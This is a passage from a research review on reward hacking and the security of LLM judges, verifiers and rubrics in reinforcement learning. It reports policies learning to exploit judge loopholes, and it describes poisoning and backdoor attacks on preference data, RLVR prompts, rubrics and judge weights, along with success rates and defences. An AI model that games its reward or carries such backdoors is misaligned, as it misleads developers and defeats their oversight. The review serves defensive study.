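A flaw in a judge does no harm in training if the policy never produces the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They call it exposure, the expected number of rewards per training step that a pattern of bad response will earn at the start:

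exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false positive rate for it

Their runs had 256 responses per step. Suppose one pattern appears in 0.5% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.9, or about 1.2 accepted responses per step. If another pattern appears in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, its exposure is about 2.0. The policy should exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

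The group tested 14 patterns of empty or manipulative responses on mathematics problems, using seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one with the highest false positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became an exploit in these runs. In six further runs with only two patterns each, the pattern with the higher exposure was again always exploited first.

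However, the researchers had to teach the policy the patterns beforehand to get these results. The original policy produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore helps explain which flaw a policy finds first, but provides little evidence of how often policies find flaws unaided. A larger policy might also discover patterns outside the list of 14.

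Here too, a verifier's accuracy did not reliably indicate how well it resisted exploitation. One verifier judged ordinary answers correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. Newer judges did better, but not uniformly. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the patterns, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of them on 84.7% of problems and hardly any of the others.

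Fixing flaws one at a time had limited value. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another 10 to 20 steps later. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the policy seldom gives a correct answer and an accepted exploit is therefore often the only response in its group to earn a reward. Under GRPO, an exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

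Developers who share a judge also share its false positive rates, but their policies may learn to exploit different flaws in it if the policies behave differently. Policies built on the same base model are more likely to exploit the same flaw.

Predicting when hacking will become dominant is harder than predicting which flaw a policy will exploit. In coding tasks, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the initial rate of hacking did not by itself determine this timing, which varied considerably even between repeated runs. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely times. By using it to reorder the same training tasks, they trained a policy for 96.6% longer without hacking.

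Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to study when policies begin to exploit them. On one set of instructions, exploitation began at step 116 for a bonus on certain words and at step 478 for a bonus on self-praise. The favoured words already tended to appear in good responses, so ordinary training made them more common, whereas self-praise was more typical of poor responses. The policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 10.5 against 8.5. Arena-Hard's judge may have rewarded the self-praise, in which case exploiting a bias planted in one judge also raised scores from another.

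Detecting hacking during training usually requires an expensive second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample some responses, then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without the rubric:

gap = average of [ log P(token without the rubric) − log P(token with the rubric) ]

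If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it tracked the panel's rubric score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward never showed when to stop. But a developer cannot use the gap to detect that the rubric leaves out something important, because it only measures progress toward the rubric.

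## What can poisoning reach now that it could not reach before?

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of material that a model learns from. A poisoner chooses a fault and tries to hide it, whereas bugs in a verifier and gaps in a rubric arise by accident. Most poisoning research is about backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as a secret word. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

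In 2023, the obvious target for an attacker who wanted to corrupt many open chat models through their rewards was a popular scalar reward model checkpoint or the preference data used to train it. Developers now take rewards from several other kinds of component, and different people control each kind.

| Component | Who can alter it | Which runs inherit the fault | How visible the fault is | Evidence that it reaches policies |
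|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar checkpoint or its preference data | The checkpoint's maker, annotators, labelling models | Runs that use the checkpoint, and reward models that learn from its labels | Low, because accuracy on ordinary data stays normal | Planted backdoors reached policies in experiments |
| Judge's weights | The judge's developer, or anyone who uploads an altered copy | Runs that use the judge for rewards, labels or filtering | Low in the weights, higher in everyday use | Hidden preferences reached small policies; backdoors remain untested in training |
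| Rubric or judge prompt | Whoever writes or edits the text | Runs that use the text, even with different judges | Anyone can read it, but a harmful edit can look like an improvement | Policies trained on the resulting labels got worse |
| Training prompts, answer key or tests | The dataset's compilers and contributors | Runs that train on the dataset, even with different verifiers | Anyone can read it, but few people read all of it | Planted prompts put backdoors in policies |
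| Verifier package | Its maintainers, and anyone whose code they accept | Runs that install the faulty version | High, because anyone can read and re-run the code | Artificial errors misled policies on simple arithmetic |

The third column shows where a fault could spread but not how many models it would affect, because nobody has counted the runs that depend on each component.

### Poisoned preference data

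In the standard early result, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used Llama 2 models and Anthropic's public preference data to simulate a malicious annotator who compares responses and marks the harmful one as better whenever the trigger is present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, the share of pairs in which it scored the safe response higher fell from 75% to 44%. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed normal even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

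Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the policy was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data. The annotator doesn't control the policy's responses during reinforcement learning or the scores they receive, so the attack works only if the reward model generalises as the attacker hopes. Less poisoned data was enough when training ran for more epochs or when the attack covered a single harmful topic. *GREAT* (2025), a later paper on backdoors in preference data, puts the share of poisoned data needed for the earlier attacks at 1% to 5%.

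One annotator would struggle to supply 5% of a large dataset, but a labelling model could easily do it. ArmoRM labelled most of the pairs used to train the first Skywork reward models, so a fault planted in it could have affected far more of Skywork's data than these attacks required.

### Backdoors in prompts with correct answers

Verifiable rewards remove the annotator and the reward model, but an attacker can still poison the training prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add prompts to a public training set. The attacker can't tamper with the verifier and doesn't know which model a developer will train.

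A verifier for mathematics can be exploited because it checks only the final answer. Guo and colleagues combined ordinary problems with harmful requests so that complying was more likely to earn the reward than refusing. The verifier worked correctly, and the answers in the key were right.

They added 200 of these prompts, about 2% on average, to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or coding. The table shows the results for mathematics. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful response to a request that includes the trigger.

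| Model | Attack success before training (%) | After clean training (%) | After poisoned training (%) | Task score, clean training | Task score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

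Attack success rose by 57 points on average, and the developer could not have detected this from the task scores. Safety without the trigger also hardly differed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 33.5 after clean training and 33.2 after poisoned training.

Some of the effect comes from the trigger itself. In a separate test of that Qwen model on three sets of harmful requests, adding the trigger raised the average success rate from 14% to 23% before any poisoning. The backdoored model reached 65%, so poisoning accounts for most of the rise.

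Attacks with the same number of poisoned prompts worked about equally well as the rest of the dataset grew, so the number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share. If this holds for much larger datasets, an attacker would need a far smaller share of the data than the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. That comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and triggers. Guo and colleagues also compared training methods directly and found supervised fine-tuning the easiest to poison, with about 50 examples matching the effect of 200 in RLVR. Reinforcement learning from a poisoned reward model was the hardest.

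The RLVR backdoor also generalised better to tasks that the training prompts did not cover. On harmful agent and coding tasks, attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor planted through fine-tuning with the same number of examples. This is probably because fine-tuning teaches a model to copy particular responses, while reinforcement learning amplifies whatever harmful behaviour the policy already occasionally produces.

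Guo and colleagues concede that the attack is easier to detect because its trigger is a long set of instructions, not a single odd word. A person reading a poisoned prompt would probably find it strange.

### Rubrics that pass their tests

Editing a rubric requires no access to the judge's weights or to the responses it will read. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) assumed a careful developer who tests every new version of a rubric on a benchmark of human preferences and accepts it only if the judge still agrees with people about as often as before. They then searched automatically for edits that would pass this test but make the judge worse on a different set of prompts.

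The largest effect was on judgments of harmlessness. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, agreement with people rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the other prompts, not far above chance. For helpfulness, the largest fall in agreement was from 61.9% to 52.4%.

The fault is in the rubric's text, so it can carry over to another judge. Ding and colleagues gave the same harmlessness rubric to two judges that had played no part in choosing it. Agreement fell from 82.2% to 60.5% with Gemma 3 27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% with DeepSeek-V3. Reading the rubrics was no protection, because in blind comparisons both human reviewers and language models tended to prefer the altered rubrics to the originals. One altered rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest choice, which sounds prudent but rewards a policy for turning away harmless questions.

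Ding and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the judge's labels, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two policies on the targeted prompts and preferred the altered-rubric policy only 40.2% of the time for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. Altered-rubric policies trained only on benchmark prompts also got worse, winning 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons, even though the judge had kept its accuracy on those prompts.

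An edit can change many of a judge's labels without changing its accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs both before and after an edit. If the two sets of 30 mistakes don't overlap, the two versions disagree on 60 pairs, and the policy learns from quite different labels. The benchmark score is the same as it would be if the judge had not changed.

Some of this damage can occur without an attacker. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the rubric at random, with no feedback on how the judge performed, agreement in the helpfulness test fell from 61.9% to 57.2%, about half of the loss from the deliberate attack. In the harmlessness test, random rewriting lowered agreement by only 2.4 points, compared with 27.9 for the attack. The threat is most relevant to widely reused rubric collections like the one from Gunjal's group. But Ding and colleagues edited one general rubric for labelling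 pairs, and nobody has yet run the same test on thousands of rubrics written for individual prompts.

### Faults inside a judge

A judge's weights are the hardest component to inspect. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of backdoored judges, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to rate responses from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of the judge's training data. The attacker wanted the judge to overrate one model, which always included the backdoor's trigger in its responses.

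The result depended heavily on the attacker's access. An attacker who could only plant text online, without choosing how anyone labelled it, raised the average score from 1.31 to 2.33 when the trigger was a rare word, but had no effect with a trigger based on style or grammar. An attacker who also chose the labels reached 2.96 with the rare word and 4.62 with the style trigger. An attacker with full control over the data raised the score from 1.51 to 4.90, and poisoning just 1% of the data got the top rating 81.2% of the time. In the main rare-word test, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary responses did not fall, though it was only 42.5% to begin with.

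Tong and colleagues did not train a policy with the backdoored judge, and it is not clear that a policy would learn to exploit the backdoor. As with ordinary loopholes, that depends on how often the policy writes the trigger, and the exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Suppose each step has 256 responses, a secret word appears in one response in a million, and the judge accepts it 94% of the time. The policy would be rewarded for the word about once in 4,000 steps and would probably never learn to use it. A style that appears in 1% of responses and succeeds 85% of the time would earn about 2.2 rewards per step, which is above the level at which policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments began to exploit a loophole. An attacker who wants to corrupt policies through a shared judge would therefore do better with a common stylistic trigger than with a secret word.

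A judge could also pass on a preference without any trigger. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5 7B write number sequences and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, choose between them. Training on those choices made the first copy more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and training on the reversed choices made it less likely. The numbers never mentioned animals, so a person checking the data would have found nothing wrong. However, the researchers chose each pair by comparing the biased judge's probabilities with a neutral judge's, which isolates the hidden preference far better than ordinary labelling would.

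Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage and used standard GRPO, with one judge's full score as the reward. The policies were small Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and each judge came from the same model as its policy. The hidden preference reached the policy in 18 of 46 valid experiments. The effects were tiny, changing the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7% on average. The animals named in the policy's answers shifted in only two experiments. When the judges instead preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the preference affected the policy's answers in four of 12 experiments.

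The most important result for shared judges is that Kim and Choi found no detectable transfer of the judge's preference in any single experiment where the judge came from the other model family, or in any of the 16 combinations they tried with 8-billion-parameter judges. A different model with the same preference expresses it through different responses, which don't move the policy in the same direction. A popular judge with a hidden preference is therefore more likely to pass it to policies built on the same model than to the other policies it scores. The reward was the probability the judge gave to the text, whereas ordinary LLM judges write a verdict, so the risk from them could be lower still.

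### Whether rules are safer

Because a verifier's code is open, outsiders could find tampering in it just as they find accidental bugs. Tampering with a judge's weights would be harder to spot because it would appear only as changes in billions of numbers. A tampered verifier package is therefore probably the easiest of these faults to find and repair, but the runs by Egashira's group suggest that a verifier that consistently accepts wrong answers could do serious harm before then.

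The case for rules is much weaker for the data they check against. People can read an answer key, but they seldom read all of it. Most of the BIRD database problems that Zhu and Kang examined contained errors. They evaluated their policies on a version of BIRD's test set in which other researchers had already corrected 161 of 498 items. If so many accidental errors could survive in a well-known public dataset, a few hundred deliberate ones could too.

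Training curves may not reveal the poisoning either. When Zhu and Kang trained a policy on an entirely wrong answer key, it earned 149% more reward on average than a policy trained on the correct key. The wrong answers were mistakes the base model already tended to make, so the policy could reproduce them easily.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a paper on noisy verifiers, offers a way to see how local such a fault can be. It summarises a verifier's reliability in one number:

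J = P(accept a correct response) − P(accept a wrong response)

Training makes correct responses more common when J is positive, but wrong responses come to dominate when J is negative. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.85. An attacker then replaces the reference answer to one problem with a common mistake that accounts for 40% of the policy's wrong responses. For that problem, the verifier now accepts no correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, so J is −0.4. If the attacker does this to 2% of the problems, training reinforces the wrong answer on every one of them, but the average J over the dataset falls only from 0.85 to about 0.83.

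Such an attack would probably reduce overall accuracy only slightly, as happened when Zhu and Kang made a tenth of an answer key wrong. An attack that concentrated the wrong answers on one subject, such as drug doses, would be more worrying. Zhu and Kang's errors were spread across general mathematics, so their results are little help in predicting the effect of a concentrated attack.

Developers use a general-purpose judge like gpt-oss-120b to supply rewards, filter training data, grade finished policies and answer ordinary questions, so a fault in it could affect several stages of the same project. If the same judge supplies the rewards and grades the finished policy, the fault could hide its own effects. People would probably notice a general bias sooner in a popular judge than in a scalar reward model that only a few developers query, because more of them would encounter its mistakes.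 They would be no quicker to notice a backdoor with a rare trigger, because almost nobody would set it off.

The safety advantage of rule-based rewards therefore comes mostly from their code. A shared verifier package is safer than a shared judge, but a large shared dataset of prompts and answers may be no safer than a judge or an old scalar reward model checkpoint.

### Experiments and known incidents

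All the attacks described here took place in experiments. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail. Its table of attacks on judges lists research demonstrations, not incidents. None of the studies discussed here reports a public case of a poisoned judge or verifier suite in a released model.

This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because backdoored models pass ordinary tests by design and few developers publish enough about their rewards for an outsider to trace a fault to its source. But the experiments give attackers advantages they might not have in practice, such as full control of a judge's training data or samples from the exact prompts on which they want the judge to fail.

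### Defences and their measured effects

The simplest precaution is to pin every component to an exact version and check its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. This would catch a package or checkpoint that someone had replaced after the developer tested it. It would also help with datasets that consist of links to web pages, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old address. None of these studies measured how much pinning helps. A hash check can't detect poison that was already in a dataset when its hash was recorded, and a developer who uses a hosted judge has no file to check.

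Audits can find faults that were there from the start, provided the auditor looks in the right place. Zhu and Kang had one person correct each database problem and a second person verify the correction, and training on the corrected set raised scores by up to 12 points. An audit of the answers would have missed the attack by Guo's group, however, because the answers were correct. The auditor would have to read the prompts. If a fraction f of the prompts is poisoned, the chance of meeting at least one in a random sample of n is:

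P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 200 of 10,000 prompts are poisoned, f is 0.02, and an auditor who reads 149 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned prompt. If 200 of 200,000 are poisoned, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 for the same chance. Since a fixed number of poisoned prompts may be enough to plant the backdoor, larger datasets would be harder to protect by sampling. An automatic search for unusually long or repetitive instructions might work better against this attack.

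A backdoor planted during RLVR is harder to remove after training than one planted during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tested two backdoor defences, which reduced the attack success rate of a fine-tuning backdoor to 28.5% and 23.5%, while the RLVR backdoor still had success rates of 57% and 61%.

Backdoored judges were easier to repair. Tong and colleagues averaged the weights of their judge, which rated single responses, with those of a second judge that compared pairs. Both judges contained a backdoor, but averaging cut the share of triggered responses given the top rating from 93.8% to zero and raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary responses from 45.0% to 53.8%. Fine-tuning the first judge further on clean data instead cut the share to 6.25% but lowered agreement to 35.0%. Both methods require access to the weights, and averaging also requires two judges built on the same base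 model.

A judge from another model family should block most of the hidden preferences that Kim and Choi studied, but it does little about a bad rubric if it uses the same one. Ding's group took a majority vote of three judges, which reduced the loss of agreement in the worst harmlessness test only from 27.9 points to 25.7. Testing the rubric on a second benchmark before accepting it reduced the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 points to 4.3, but had no effect on that harmlessness result.

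Re-grading the finished policy without the suspect rubric was more informative. DeepSeek-V3 and two scalar reward models, none of which supplied the training labels, all tended to rank policies trained with the original rubric higher than those trained with the altered one. A developer could run a similar check by comparing the trained policy with the model it started from, since training with the altered rubric often produced no improvement. Such a check can reveal a general decline in quality, but will catch a backdoor only if the test prompts happen to contain the trigger.

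## Do several judges, or a model's own judge, spread the dependence?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one outside judge can combine several judges' verdicts or have the policy judge its own responses. Combining judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the rubric attack by Ding's group, a majority vote of three judges removed little of the damage because all three used the same bad rubric. Judges from different developers can share mistakes too, so a panel gives less protection than its size suggests.

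### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose n judges score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If all the errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the error in the average score has this variance:

variance = (σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

The average of m judges with unrelated errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated judges that would do as well as the panel, by the same formula as for overlapping rubric criteria:

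effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation r of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

The formula assumes equal variances and a plain average. If a developer averages a judge whose error variance is 1 with an unrelated judge whose error variance is 9, the average has an error variance of 2.5, worse than the first judge alone. The formula also doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

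### Measured correlations

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across developers.

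Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. For each item, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

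Some of this correlation may come from the labels, because people disagreed about many items. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on pairs of responses from *RewardBench*, a task closer to supplying a reward. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes. They used the same human labels as Kohli, so their result is not fully independent confirmation.

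Choosing judges from different developers lowered their correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The table shows four of its panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

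| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge (%) | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Six strong models and five small ones | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

Among the six strong judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a strong judge and a small one. Mixing strong and weak judges therefore gave the highest effective number, but the three strongest judges were more accurate together than the mixed panel. On a separate set of 300 safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

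Wrong labels could explain part of the high correlation among strong judges, because every judge that answers a mislabelled pair correctly is marked wrong on it. If 3% of labels were wrong and the judges' real mistakes were independent at a rate of 5%, their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.33. Hossain's group used the second version of *RewardBench*, which Kohli avoided because language models had supplied some of its labels.

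*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The typical correlation among people is 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasting is a poor guide to judging, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

Judges can also prefer different responses while largely agreeing on the responses' attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. Much of their disagreement came from how heavily they weighted the attributes. A developer who mainly wants different priorities could therefore reweight one judge's attribute verdicts. In the study, reweighting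 raised average agreement with reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. But when judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so a second judge may be more useful for catching false claims.

### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge tends to overrate models that make the same mistakes as it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version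 of the test.

This favouritism can also reach a model through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B on each set and then had the three original models compare the resulting students. For each student, they measured how far the win rate from its own teacher exceeded the average of the win rates from the two teachers being compared:

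excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than its average. If there are no ties, Gemini's student gets the same 20% excess when Gemini is the judge. The leakage score is the average of the two excesses, which is 20%.

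In the actual experiment, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It fell as the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data became more distant:

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9 |
| A model in a newer series from the same developer | 2.8 |

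The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, but both could still be biased. The measure only compares two judges with each other, so it misses any preference they share.

Training on a model's preferences caused much less leakage than training on its text. When the teachers only chose between pairs of responses for DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%, which is reassuring for developers who use a judge only for labels. Olmo 3 Think is closer to the riskier case of training on the judge's text, because Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses for its DPO training and then scored its chat responses. Li and colleagues measured bias only in evaluation, so their results don't show how much such an overlap distorts a reward.

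Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that judges favour their own model or family, though the size of the effect varies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Neither naming the models nor removing the rubric changed this much. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges gave their own family the largest advantage, although GPT-5's bias was much smaller than that of Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude judge gave Claude agents a bonus of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, which did not change the agents' ranking. By contrast, a Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was slightly harsher on its own family than other judges were. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that simple comparisons can confuse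 bias with real differences in quality.

### Training with two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affects the trained policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and scientific rubrics from Gunjal's group, changing only the source of the reward. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating, and each run lasted 100 steps with 64 responses per step. The table shows scores on English HealthBench conversations. The main grader was gpt-4o-mini, and GLM-5.3-Flash regraded some policies as a check.

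| Reward in training | Graded by gpt-4o-mini (%) | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disagreements | 34.7 | 32.2 |
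| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, weighted and dropping disagreements | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The 4.3-point gap between the best and worst single judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, scores ranged from 34.5% with DeepSeek to 40.6% with the best single judge. Response length also varied with the judge. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 97% of responses from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters, compared with 16% for the one trained with Gemini and 4% for the untrained model.

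gpt-4o-mini's narrow lead among single judges probably reflects its second job as the grader. The policies trained with OpenAI judges lost the most when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them, which is what we would expect if they had learned to please a particular grader. The short runs may have helped gpt-4o-mini too. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained for longer on medical prompts, the HealthBench score of their gpt-4o-mini policy peaked at 29.3% at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score was still rising at the end of the run, at 31.6%. The two groups used different policies and settings, but a judge that does well in a short run may be a poor choice for a long one.

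A plain average of two judges' ratings did not help. In medicine it scored 3.1 points below DeepSeek alone, and in science it reached 36.3%, well below the best single judge.

The group's better method starts by measuring each judge's confidence. Instead of taking only the rating the judge outputs, it uses the probability p(k) that the judge gives to each rating k from 1 to 5. The judge's expected rating E is the sum of k · p(k), and V is the variance of the rating around E. The weight and the reward are then:

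weight = 1 / (1 + V)

reward = (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂) / (5 · (w₁ + w₂))

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 4, so V is 0 and its weight is 1. The other splits its probability equally between 2 and 4, so E is 3, V is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (4 + 1.5)/1.5, or about 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. Dividing by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

The method then drops any response on which the judges disagree too much. In the medical runs, the threshold was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. A dropped response receives the average reward of the others in its group, so its advantage under GRPO is zero and it doesn't affect the policy. If the other three responses in a group of four have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the dropped one receives 0.6.

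In one case from later runs, a rubric required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued the opposite. gpt-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and a newer DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96, so the method ignored it. Across those runs, gpt-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases. The main benefit there may be protection from one lenient judge. (The group had to use the newer judge because DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer returned the probabilities, an example of the risk with hosted judges.)

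In medicine, weighting and dropping together beat the best single judge by 2.5 points under the original grader and by 2.3 points under GLM-5.3-Flash. Weighting alone did not beat it. Dropping alone worked for Gemini and DeepSeek under the original grader, but under GLM-5.3-Flash the resulting policy scored below the one trained with DeepSeek alone. For DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini, dropping with ordinary whole-number ratings gave 29.5%, worse than either judge alone. In science, the full method reached 41.2%, but its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

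The medical results are also sensitive to the threshold. For Gemini and DeepSeek, on a smaller set of test prompts, the score was 31.4% without dropping, 33.0% with a threshold of 0.30 and 27.3% with a threshold of 0.35. The 0.35 threshold dropped only about 2% of responses, so the four-point loss suggests that training runs vary a good deal by chance. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include that variation.

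Mistakes that both judges make are beyond the reach of this method. If each judge accepts a fraction p of faulty responses and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept the same one is:

P(both accept) = p² + r · p · (1 − p)

If each judge is wrong on 10% of cases, both are wrong on 1% of cases when their errors are unrelated, 1.6% when the correlation is 0.07, and 6% when it is 0.56. At 0.56, the judges share more than half of their mistakes, so they don't disagree on those cases. An exploit like the one that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would earn a high reward from that pair.

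### A policy that judges itself

Self-judging, as in DeepSeek-V4, needs no outside supplier. It relies on the idea that a model can recognise a better response than it usually writes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short fiction by training Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout.

For each prompt, the policy wrote eight stories and the judge compared them in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward on a criterion was the share of the other seven stories that it beat. Every 100 steps, the group added a criterion, gave it half the total weight, and split the other half equally among the older criteria. The group chose this pace because policies trained on a single criterion wrote worse stories overall after about 100 steps, even while they kept improving on that criterion.

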